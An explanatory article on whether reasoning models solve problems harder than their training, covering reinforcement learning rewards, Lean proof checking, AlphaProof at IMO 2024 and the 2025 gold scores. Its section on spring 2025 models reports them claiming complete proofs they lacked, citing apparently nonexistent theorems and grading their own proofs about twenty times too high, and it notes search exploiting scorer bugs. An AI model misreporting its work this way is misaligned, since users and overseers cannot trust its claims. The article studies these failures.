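# Olympiad and research-level mathematics as tests of difficulty transfer in reasoning models

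## What it means to solve problems harder than those trained on

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually start by training a neural network to predict text in a very large body of writing. They then apply reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, an automatic check marks each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Mathematics suits this second stage because a computer can check many mathematical answers with little computation. Between 2024 and 2026, these models went from a silver-medal score to perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world championship for secondary-school students, and then solved famous open problems.

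These episodes bear on the more general question of whether training on problems of one difficulty equips a system to solve harder ones. Because people have plenty of solved problems to train on but no answer key for the unsolved ones, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* whether human supervision on easy tasks alone could produce a model that does well on hard ones.

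### Rewards from an automatic check

A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the known one or whether a computer accepts a formal proof. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training procedure for two small Nvidia models. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a rule-based program gives 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the reasoning. Because of this check, the team excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions, which a model can guess, and proof problems, which the program cannot grade. Rewarding whole proofs written in ordinary prose requires another kind of grader.

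The algorithm then compares attempts at the same problem with each other. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, so that the average reward is 0.25. The method Wang and colleagues use, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the spread within the group. Each success ends up with a weight of about +1.7 and each failure with about −0.6, and training moves the model towards the successes and away from the failures. Now suppose all eight fail. Every reward is 0, the average is 0, and so every weight is 0. The problem contributes nothing to the update. (The same happens when all eight succeed.)

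*LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) calls a problem that no attempt solves a "cliff". It points out that cliffs give no training signal, even though they lie just beyond the model's ability, where a signal would help most. In *Re²* (2026), reinforcement learning failed to teach a model to solve questions on which its initial accuracy was zero. Because problems that a model always or never solves give no signal, Wang and colleagues remove them after each pass through the data. They bring back each removed hard problem with 10% probability, in case the model has become able to solve it.

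That can happen because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on one it sometimes solves can help it solve another that it never has. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) isolated this effect with a puzzle. The model receives a list of connections describing a star, a central point with several arms, and must write out the path from the centre to the tip of one arm. A small model never solved stars with ten arms of ten points each, and its success rate stayed at zero after training with each of four reinforcement learning methods. A copy trained only on stars with five arms of five points each solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten stars.

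Only some easy puzzles had this effect. Stars with only two arms taught the model to explore two arms and then answer, which is useless on a star with ten. Stars whose arms had only two points taught it to look up a single connection. The easy puzzles had to be hard enough to require a search procedure that works at any size, because that procedure is what the model carried over to harder puzzles. This result comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters on an artificial task, so it shows that transfer can happen but not how far it extends in mathematics.

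### What counts as harder

Difficulty transfer, also called easy-to-hard generalization, is a model's success on problems harder than those it was trained on, as a result of that training. To test for it, an experimenter chooses a measure of difficulty and a cutoff, rewards the model only for problems at or below the cutoff, and compares its performance on harder problems before and after training. Both versions must have the same test-time compute, which is the computation used to solve a test problem, whether through longer reasoning, more attempts, or more copies of the model. Neither version may have been exposed to the solutions.

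The choice of measure matters more than it seems, because the usual three disagree.

- **Human solve rate** is the share of some group of people who solve the problem. It depends heavily on the group, and for an open problem it is zero by definition.
- **Human hours** is the time a competent person needs. For a solved problem an expert can estimate it. For an open one there is only the time already spent without success, and that may be decades of work by hundreds of people or an afternoon by the one person who posed it.
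- **The model's own success rate** per attempt is the measure that developers use to choose training problems. The procedure in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) is typical: sample 16 attempts per problem, and keep the problems that the model solves between 1 and 15 times.

The star puzzle shows how much these measures can differ. A patient child could trace a ten-by-ten star, but the untrained model never did. The third measure also changes during training, since a problem with a 0% solve rate in the first week may reach 30% by the third week and start to earn rewards. At low solve rates, the measure is noisy. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will fail all 16 attempts in a sample about 72% of the time, so a problem recorded as "never solved" is often one the model would solve with more attempts.

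A clean way to test difficulty transfer is to train a model on the easier tiers of a graded problem set and test it on the harder ones. Sun and colleagues did this with MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels. They gave their models human solutions for levels 1 to 3 only and tested them on all five. Controlled studies of this kind have often found limited transfer, including *OMEGA* (2025), where the gains from training on easy levels flattened out, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025).

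None of the famous public results is a controlled test of whether a model can solve problems harder than those it trained on. Companies seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how hard the hardest training problems were. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers yearly, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, with training data and training compute among the most opaque areas. Announcements that a system solved a problem also rarely include the earlier model's results at the same budget or a list of the problems the system failed to solve.

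Another concern is contamination, the presence of a problem's solution, or most of it, in the data a model trained on or can look up. Wang and colleagues filtered their training set for overlap with the common tests by matching runs of nine consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). This kind of filter catches copies but misses problems that someone has translated or reworded, or that appear as lemmas in papers on other topics. New problems avoid contamination only briefly, until people post solutions.

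### What repeated attempts can do

A model that solves a problem on 0.2% of its attempts will almost certainly fail on any single attempt. But if the attempts are independent and a perfect checker picks out any success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. A second model that solves the same problem on 20% of its attempts needs only ten attempts to reach a similar chance, 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Someone told only that each model "solved the problem" could not tell that the second is a hundred times as likely to succeed on a single attempt.

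This is a serious confusion when studying difficulty transfer. The model with a 0.2% success rate may have had the same rate before any reinforcement learning, in which case it solved the problem because it was allowed many attempts, and training did not help.

The formula is also optimistic. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that it is an upper bound whenever attempts are correlated, as they are when success rates vary between problems or between sessions. Suppose a model's average success rate on ten problems is 0.2% because it solves one of them 2% of the time and the other nine never. The formula predicts that the model will solve most of the ten if it makes 1,000 attempts at each, but it will solve only one.

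Search also needs a way to recognise a correct answer. Without a checker, a system has to choose among its own answers, usually by taking the most common one, which is typically wrong on a hard problem. More attempts then only make the system more confident in the wrong answer. Bay and Yearick conclude that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer rather than producing one.

A slightly faulty checker also does harm, mostly to the weaker model. If the checker passes 1% of wrong answers, the model with a 0.2% success rate produces, in 1,000 attempts, about two right answers and ten wrong ones that pass, so a passing answer is right about one time in six. The model with a 20% success rate produces about two right answers in ten attempts and almost never a false pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reviews earlier work that found the same limit in software engineering, where wrong programs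 that pass unit tests cap the accuracy of resampling.

### Four kinds of checker

Matching the final answer is the way to check a solution that takes the least work, but it misses bad reasoning that lands on the right number, and it inherits every error in the answer key. Wang and colleagues found so many scanning and parsing errors in one public collection that they had another model re-solve its problems, up to eight times each, and dropped those where the majority answer disagreed with the key.

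Human graders can read a whole proof and give partial credit, but they are slow and can miss a gap in a long argument written in an unfamiliar style. An Olympiad coordinator who blogs as vEnhance writes that graders try the problem themselves and then spend most of a day drafting a marking scheme before seeing any student papers.

**A scorer** is a program that rates a proposed mathematical object with a number, such as how many circles an arrangement fits into a square. It works well for search because it ranks failures as well as successes. However, a search process will exploit bugs and rounding errors in the scorer, and the score does not show whether a better object exists.

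**Lean** is a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. It comes closest to the perfect checker in the calculation above. But Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel checks only the first. Even that check needs care, because a file can contain "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, or assume an extra axiom that makes the theorem trivial to prove. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones and recommends a tool called comparator for them. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, that several independent kernels accept the proof, and that the proof uses no unapproved axioms.

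*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug, since fixed, that let a proof command report success without an ordinary kernel check.

The larger gap is statement fidelity, or whether the theorem proved in Lean matches the problem mathematicians posed. Errors in translating a problem into Lean are hard to see. Lean's arithmetic gives every operation a value, so 2/0 equals 0, and 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers. A formula that looks right can therefore mean something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, many of them about variants of the same problem, and the team could mechanically certify 398 as real faults. Some translations had dropped a condition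 or half of the question.

Some faulty formal statements assumed a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. One draft required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence, but in Lean zero counts as a period of any sequence, so no positive N could qualify and the theorem was vacuously true. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) gives a subtler case, a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. The statement passed a faithfulness check that translated it back into ordinary mathematics, and only a review of the proof revealed that two of its hypotheses contradicted each other. A bad translation can also make a true theorem unprovable.

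### The Olympiad as a measuring stick

The IMO has six problems, worth seven points each, split between two sittings of four and a half hours on consecutive days. Contestants must write complete proofs without calculators. Graders from the host's team and the leaders of the contestant's country agree on each mark. The problems get harder within each day, so Problems 3 and 6 are normally the hardest. More than 600 students take part each year, and only a few, sometimes one or none, score all 42 points.

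The IMO has advantages as a test of difficulty transfer because its problems are new, it requires proofs instead of bare answers, and the human solve rate is known. The IMO's *Results* page lists 630 contestants in 2025, of whom 72 won gold with 35 points or more, the equivalent of five complete solutions. Silver began at 28 points, one problem lower, and six problems are a very small sample for judging a model. The contest also measures difficulty only for humans, and it does not set how many attempts a model may make or what it was trained on.

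### Five questions for every case

The answers to five questions determine how strongly a solved problem counts as evidence of difficulty transfer. These questions overlap with the reporting checklist that Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose for AI-assisted mathematics in *From Solvers to Research*.

1. What did the system train on? A complete answer covers the problems, the source of the rewards and any filter against contamination.
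2. How far did the test lie from the training problems, and by which of the three measures?
3. How much search did the system use? This includes failed attempts, parallel agents and, for some systems, test-time training, which keeps updating the model's weights on variants of the very problem it must solve.
4. How much did people help? They may have picked the problem, translated it into Lean, chosen between promising lines or rewritten the proof.
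5. Who checked the result, and what exactly did they check? A Lean proof of a narrower statement, a grader's seven points and a specialist's reading of a manuscript support different claims, and none of them can show by itself that a result is new.

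## AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 at the 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind ran two systems on the six problems of that year's IMO. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved Problems 1 and 6 in algebra and Problem 2 in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2, which handles only plane geometry, solved Problem 4. Neither system solved Problem 3 or Problem 5, both in combinatorics. Each solved problem earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver range. Gold began at 29, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it.

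No AI system had reached a medal score before, and only five contestants solved Problem 6. But the systems did not work under contest conditions. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the problems by hand into formal languages. The systems then spent minutes on one problem and up to three days on others, while contestants had nine hours for all six. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions under the IMO's rules.

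### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Unlike the reasoning models described so far, AlphaProof builds a proof one Lean command at a time, and Lean checks each command. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, and Chen and Jiang (2026) describe its components in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*.

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is a text that lists what remains to be proved and what the player may assume. A move is a tactic, a command that changes the position. For example, to prove that every natural number is even or odd, a player can begin with the tactic "intro n", which picks an arbitrary number n and leaves the goal of showing that n is even or odd. Lean either carries out the tactic or rejects it. The player loses one point per move, so the shortest proof scores best. When a tactic splits a goal in two (proving "P and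 Q" requires proving P and proving Q), only the longer branch counts toward the score.

At each point in a proof, a neural network proposes tactics, each with a probability, and estimates how far away the end of the proof is. DeepMind trained the network first to predict code and mathematical text, and then to imitate the human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library, before training it further with reinforcement learning.

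The network's first suggestion is often wrong, so AlphaProof combines it with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess, shogi and Go. The search starts from the theorem and moves down the tree of positions, favouring branches that look promising and branches it has hardly tried. When it reaches a position it has not fully explored, the network proposes several tactics, Lean runs them, and the network rates the resulting positions. The search passes these ratings back up the branch and uses them to choose its next path. Where a tactic has split the goal, the search turns first to the part that looks hardest, because the longest branch determines the score. Every proof that Lean accepts becomes training data for the network.

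This training needs far more formal problems than people have written, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million ordinary problems, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but that did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and it can learn from either result. Accurate translation matters much more when someone is judging a result than it does in training.

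A scheduler chooses AlphaProof's practice problems, favouring those that the system has never solved or solves only some of the time. It allots more search to problems that remain unsolved after many attempts. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, set aside most of the problems that their model never solved. AlphaProof can keep such problems because a longer search may find a first proof.

The scheduler makes AlphaProof's training difficulty hard to define. The problems already reached Olympiad level by human standards, though perhaps not the level of an IMO Problem 6. Measured by AlphaProof's own success rate, they were always at the limit of its ability, which kept changing during training.

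### Test-time training

AlphaProof kept learning during the contest on problems it still could not solve after this general training. For each one, a language model generated many variants. Some were simpler, some were more general, and some moved the question to a similar setting or slightly changed an assumption. For a problem about every function that satisfies a certain equation, one variant might also assume that the function is increasing, and another might ask only for its value at zero.

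AlphaProof then starts from its generally trained network and runs the same reinforcement learning loop on only this small collection, which includes the target. It proves the variants it can, trains on those proofs and tries the rest again. Each round of training updates the weights, which may let the system prove variants it could not prove before. The loop stops when the system proves the target, which may take days.

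This avoids the cliff problem because easier variants of the target problem give rewards from the start. Prakash and Buvanesh's star puzzle relied on the same effect, but people chose the easier puzzles, whereas AlphaProof's programs start from the target and generate easier variants themselves.

Chen and Jiang report that, after this extra training on variants of a problem, the network often finds proofs that the general network misses even after days of search. If so, the gain comes from what the network learned on the variants and not only from more attempts. A strict comparison would give both versions the same total computation, since generating and proving the variants also takes days of machine time.

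### AlphaGeometry 2 and the role of search

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry to the known facts until nothing new follows. Many Olympiad problems need an auxiliary point, one that the problem doesn't mention. The language model proposes such points, and the engine tries again with each one.

Problem 4 asks for a proof that two angles in a diagram add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, so that angle AEB is a right angle. This created pairs of similar triangles, which the engine used to complete the proof. The system finished 19 seconds after receiving the translated problem.

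AlphaGeometry 2's language model learned from about 300 million synthetic theorems (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*). A program draws a random diagram, the engine deduces everything it can, and a second pass works backwards from each fact to the premises it needs. The process uses no human problems, which rules out contamination from that source. The training uses no rewards either, since the model only learns to predict the text of the theorems and their proofs.

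The full system solves 42 of the 50 formal problems that the team made from the IMO's geometry questions of 2000 to 2024. An average gold medallist would solve about 41. The language model's direct guesses account for only a small part of the system's score. The engine alone solves 16 problems. The other 26 need auxiliary points, and the model's single best guess leads to a proof in only two of them, while 32 varied guesses lead to proofs in nine. Most of the remaining successes depend on a tree search that tries many points in sequence.

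Later work made the role of search even clearer. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a program that added auxiliary points at random and solved 25 of 30 past IMO problems, as many as the first AlphaGeometry. With simple heuristics for choosing the points, it solved 28. The program also solved Problem 4 from 2024 in under 20 seconds. That problem scored only 2.5 on a difficulty scale where the hardest problems in the study scored between 6 and 7. It is therefore poor evidence of difficulty transfer, and the 2024 result is interesting for the three problems AlphaProof solved.

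### The time limit and the hand translation

Critics of the silver medal pointed to the days of computing and the human translators. DeepMind's researchers raised the same two points a year later, when they had a better result. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes them as saying that the 2024 systems needed experts to translate the problems and two to three days of computation, whereas the new model read the official problems and finished within the time limit.

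The time limit matters more for whether "silver medal" is a fair label than for difficulty transfer, because elapsed time measures search only loosely. With ten times as many chips, AlphaProof might have finished in one sitting instead of three days without being any better at mathematics. The total computation and the number of failed attempts would be more informative.

Hand translation is harder to assess. A faithful Lean statement reveals nothing about the proof, and a careful human translator lowers the risk that the system proves the wrong theorem. But translating can involve mathematical work. Chervonyi and colleagues write that it often means recasting a problem in another form, and that it takes background knowledge and problem-solving skill. Gemini translated 33 of the 44 geometry problems they gave it. They also had to extend AlphaGeometry's formal language, because the first version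 could not express sums of angles like the one in Problem 4.

AlphaProof also had help from a general language model. Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 ask for an answer, such as all pairs of numbers with a given property, and a Lean theorem has to state that answer before anyone can prove it. According to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in Wieser's forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, generated hundreds of candidate answers for these problems, and the correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof could eliminate a wrong candidate by disproving the corresponding statement. The system had the right answer to Problem 5 among its candidates but failed to prove it, which suggests that proof was the bottleneck there.

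Lean and two eminent graders checked the results, and few AI results of the time had better support. Readers in the forum thread still raised some issues. One copied a printed proof of a university competition problem into a newer version of Lean and got an error because one of Lean's tactics had changed. Eric Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, explained how to find the right version. Another reader asked in February 2026 why one chart in the paper marked Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved when the paper also printed a complete proof of it. Nobody in the thread had answered by the end of that month. The chart may show a separate run with a different budget, but that is a guess.

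### One leap or many small steps

Taken by itself, AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 looks like transfer to a much harder problem. The problem was new, so AlphaProof could not have learned the solution beforehand, and more than 99% of contestants failed to solve it. Gowers called the program's ability to come up with a non-obvious construction very impressive and well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

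Test-time training makes the jump in difficulty look smaller. DeepMind reported that the training loop ran on variations of the contest problems until the system found full solutions. For a problem solved this way, the relevant jump is from the hardest variant AlphaProof had already proved to the problem itself, and that jump may have been small. A variant could even contain the main idea of the solution, which would make the last step easy. On this reading, AlphaProof worked up to the contest problem through variants that its own programs had generated from it, none much harder than the one before.

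Small steps in difficulty still count as transfer. Nobody gave AlphaProof proofs of the variants, so at each step its practice on solved problems had to help with an unsolved one. If that keeps happening, a system can eventually solve problems much harder than the ones it started with. The disagreement is then about whether a program can always find intermediate problems that are easy enough to solve and close enough to the target to be useful. This is plausible for Olympiad problems, because competition mathematics is full of special cases and simplifications that a language model has seen before, but in research mathematicians may not know which special cases are informative. AlphaProof's failures on Problems 3 and 5 suggest that useful intermediate problems sometimes run out even at the Olympiad.

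Test-time training uses a great deal of computation to specialise a network for one problem. Success on that problem is no evidence that the original, general network could solve similar problems without the extra training.

In *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog post from before the 2025 contest, Lemmata treated AlphaProof's failures as more informative than its successes. The medium and hard problems that AlphaProof missed seemed to need deeper understanding and creativity, and Lemmata wondered whether this kind of training only lets a system grind out essentially straightforward solutions. Problem 6 fits this view awkwardly, because AlphaProof solved it and contestants found it the hardest. AlphaProof also failed on two problems that more contestants solved. Different problems are therefore hard for people and for AlphaProof, so the human solve rate is a poor guide to how far the system had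 moved beyond its training.

DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that AlphaProof has trouble with other forms of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the publisher's summary of the paper. Chen and Jiang explain that one reason is that research often requires new definitions, while Mathlib already defines every concept that an Olympiad proof needs.

### What has overtaken AlphaProof

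Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that an advanced version of Gemini, working in plain language, reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad, a year after the silver medal. Systems that write Lean proofs also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic that reached gold level on the same Olympiad. It also reports that on the 2025 Putnam competition, a twelve-problem contest for North American undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven problems, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all twelve.

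AlphaProof needed 80 million formal statements and a purpose-built tree search to solve three Olympiad problems. Less than two years later, Numina-Lean-Agent produced Lean proofs for every problem in an undergraduate competition. According to Jiang and colleagues, it uses a general-purpose coding agent with Lean and search tools, without any training specific to proving theorems.

AlphaProof is still in use as a component of larger systems. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes one in which copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write proof sketches (Lean files with gaps) and can call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. DeepMind has also used the name for a newer system, AlphaProof Nexus, which has settled open problems.

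## The 2025 Olympiad: gold-medal scores in plain language

A year after AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned a silver-medal score with formal proofs, two language models earned gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary English. Only four months earlier, the public reasoning models had been very bad at writing such proofs. No program can check these proofs the way Lean checks formal ones.

### Public models in March 2025

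In early 2025 the best reasoning models matched strong students on the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Contamination may account for some of this, since *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new contests as soon as the problems come out, found strong signs of it in results on the 2024 AIME. The AIME also gives no credit for reasoning. The students who do best on it go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO.

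Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave reasoning models the USAMO problems within hours of their release. Each model tried every problem four times. Two graders marked each proof, with partial credit allowed. All the graders had been members of national IMO teams or finalists in the selection for one. The best of the first six models averaged 2 points out of 42, just under 5%. The team later added five more models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's newest model, averaged 10.3 points, and a May update of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 12.6, or 30%. Most of these points came from Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. No model averaged even one point on the other four.

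The most common error was faulty logic. Claude 3.7, for example, proved a claim for one index and then applied it to all indices. Other models called a crucial step trivial, or asserted that a pattern in small cases always holds. Most models tried the same wrong strategy in every attempt. When Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck, it often cited theorems that do not seem to exist. The models almost always claimed success. Only o3, in two attempts at Problem 2, admitted that it had no rigorous solution.

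Petrov and colleagues blame some of this on training with automatically checked answers. Problem 5 asks for all positive integers with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly deduced that every even number works, but then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer, as if a program would be checking for a single number.

The models couldn't grade proofs either. Petrov and colleagues gave three of them the marking scheme and a correct solution, but their scores were still up to 22 times too high. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. Training a model on proofs with automatic rewards would have required a much better grader.

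### Two scores of 35

The 2025 IMO took place in Queensland, Australia, in July. On 19 July Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved Problems 1 to 5. Willison (2025) reproduces the conditions Wei gave: the contestants' time limit, no tools or internet, the official problem statements, and proofs written in natural language. Two days later Luong and Lockhart announced the same result for Google's Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Both models scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Five students scored 42, according to Arab News' *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

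Most forecasters had expected the first AI gold medal to come later. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a commentary that collects reactions to the result, includes median predictions of the year it would happen. The median was 2043 in July 2021 and still 2026 in July 2024.

### Problem 6

Neither model solved Problem 6. In it, Matilda places rectangular tiles, without overlaps, on a grid with 2025 rows and 2025 columns so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. The task is to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

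The minimum is 2112 tiles, compared with 4048 for the obvious plan of leaving the diagonal uncovered. That plan needs one tile on each side of the gap in every row, except the first and last rows, which need only one tile. On a 4-by-4 grid, it takes six tiles. If Matilda instead leaves open the second square of the first row, the fourth of the second, the first of the third and the third of the fourth, she needs only five, with one 2-by-2 tile in the middle and four dominoes around the edges. A larger version of this pattern works for 2025 because 2025 is 45 squared.

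A contestant must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. *20260206 notes on imo 2025* (2026) takes the longest chain of uncovered squares that rises from left to right and the longest that falls. If their lengths are a and b, then a × b is at least 2025, so a + b is at least 90. The paper then colours 2025 + a + b + 1 sides of uncovered squares, chosen so that no tile can touch two of them. At most four coloured sides lie on the edge of the grid. Each of the others touches a different tile, so Matilda needs at least 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2112 tiles.

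Willison reports that only 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks on this problem, and only 55 more got partial credit. Neither company has explained its model's failure in detail. The most likely explanation is that the models never found the pinwheel. MathArena's marking scheme gave one point for a construction with 2112 tiles, and no AI system earned it.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) includes one failed attempt in full. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in the paper's pipeline, found the diagonal plan, which uses 4048 tiles, and then tried to prove that no plan uses fewer. Its proof assumed that every tile lies wholly to the left of the gaps or wholly to the right. The middle tile of the 4-by-4 pinwheel violates that assumption because it lies left of the gap in the second row and right of the gap in the third.

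OpenAI's model submitted no solution to Problem 6. Wei said that the model "knew" it had no correct solution, and counted this among the early signs that the research was working. If the model did recognize this, it was a change from the spring, when models almost always claimed a complete proof even if they hadn't found one.

### How hard the five solved problems were

vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, calls Problems 1 to 5 surprisingly accessible and Problem 6 brutal. The blogger is Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who was one of the graders for Problem 3. Chen started on that problem at five in the morning and had a full solution on paper by six, though Chen normally feels lucky to solve a problem in that position within four and a half hours. As many as 45 contestants tied on 35 points.

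Chen also rates the difficulty of every IMO problem, and gave Problem 1 a 5, Problems 4 and 5 a 15, Problem 2 a 20, Problem 3 a 25 and Problem 6 a 50. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) bases its argument on these ratings. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that time got a 50. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, though this was two months after that contest, so solutions were already online. The models at the 2025 IMO therefore faced five problems no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and one much harder than anything an AI system had solved.

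Problem 3, for example, concerns functions f on the positive integers such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. It asks for the smallest c that guarantees f(n) ≤ cn. A solver can substitute primes for a and b, learn something about f each time, and work from there to the answer, 4. Both companies' proofs take the same route as the human ones.

Problem 1 fits this pattern less well. In it, n lines together cover a triangular array of points, and the problem asks how many of them can be parallel to none of the triangle's sides. The key is that for n of 4 or more, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing it leaves the same problem with one line fewer, and this repeats until n is 3. Chen writes the reduction in a sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's models each took paragraphs of algebra. No public model solved the problem in MathArena's tests, although it was the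 easiest of the six for people. Epoch AI attributes this to weak spatial intuition, which the stronger models could work around with more thinking time.

As with AlphaProof, a problem's difficulty for humans was a poor guide to its difficulty for the models. But later work with public models supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the gold scores are mainly evidence of reliability. The experimental models had one submission per problem and produced five plain-language proofs without a logical gap, with no program to check them.

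### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI published the proofs but described the training only in general terms. Wei attributed the result to "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", and said that progress on proofs had required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. His colleague Noam Brown said that the model thinks for hours, while OpenAI's first reasoning model thought for seconds. Jerry Tworek, also at OpenAI, said the team had done very little work specific to the IMO. But Brown also mentioned months of collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematical data, so the training may still have included a lot of Olympiad material.

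According to Luong and Lockhart, Google trained the contest version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques on data for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The team also gave it a curated collection of high-quality solutions and included general hints on approaching IMO problems in its instructions. These additions may not have mattered much. DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a Deep Think system without any of the IMO material reached the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. Luong told Axios that the contest model was very close to the main Gemini model that Google already offered.

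Neither company disclosed how hard its training problems were, how many lines of reasoning ran in parallel or how much computation they took, and neither published an earlier model's score under the same conditions. Wei measured difficulty by the time a top human needs per problem, which is about one minute for MATH, ten for the AIME and a hundred for the IMO. But these are the tests that successive models passed, and they don't show what problems the gold-medal model trained on.

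The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, explained on social media why the missing details matter. Suppose a team leader lets six students work on the same problem together, steers them away from dead ends, submits only their best solution, and quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough. Students who would struggle to win bronze under normal rules might then win gold reliably. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* argues that almost all high-school students would still score zero with nearly all of this help, so the objections affect comparisons between models but don't undermine the achievement. That is a fair reply to people who doubted the achievement, but judging difficulty transfer requires knowing how many attempts were discarded, and that number is missing.

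### Who checked the proofs

OpenAI chose three former IMO medallists, who graded each of its proofs independently and agreed unanimously on the scores. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria they used for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score of 35 points and praised the proofs as clear and precise.

Some graders objected to the word "official". *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer who helped set and grade the contest, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few individual coordinators is very different from going through the people who ran the marking. At a dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of one AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark solutions on the spot. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes the same scene and says the marking lacked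 the confidential marking schemes, the leaders' input and the discussion among coordinators that keeps marks consistent. Neither post names the company, so this may not describe how Google got its marks.

The dispute has little to do with whether the proofs are correct. Both companies posted their proofs, and readers went through them. One commenter under the coordinator's post read both companies' solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected them all to get full marks, despite OpenAI's odd, terse prose and an argument on Problem 4 that kept returning to earlier points.

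The checks could not cover how the models had produced the proofs. Google said in its announcement that the IMO's review did not extend to its system or the underlying model. Dolinar, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, said the IMO could not verify how much computation the models had used, whether humans had been involved or whether the results could be reproduced.

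### The timing of OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI announced its score at about six in the evening, Australian time, on the day of the closing ceremony. Brown said the announcement came after the ceremony, and the volunteer grader, who criticized OpenAI's conduct, put it within an hour of the students receiving their medals. An early post in the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* wrongly accused the company of announcing before the ceremony, and passed on a coordinator's view that the jury and coordinators generally found this "rude and inappropriate".

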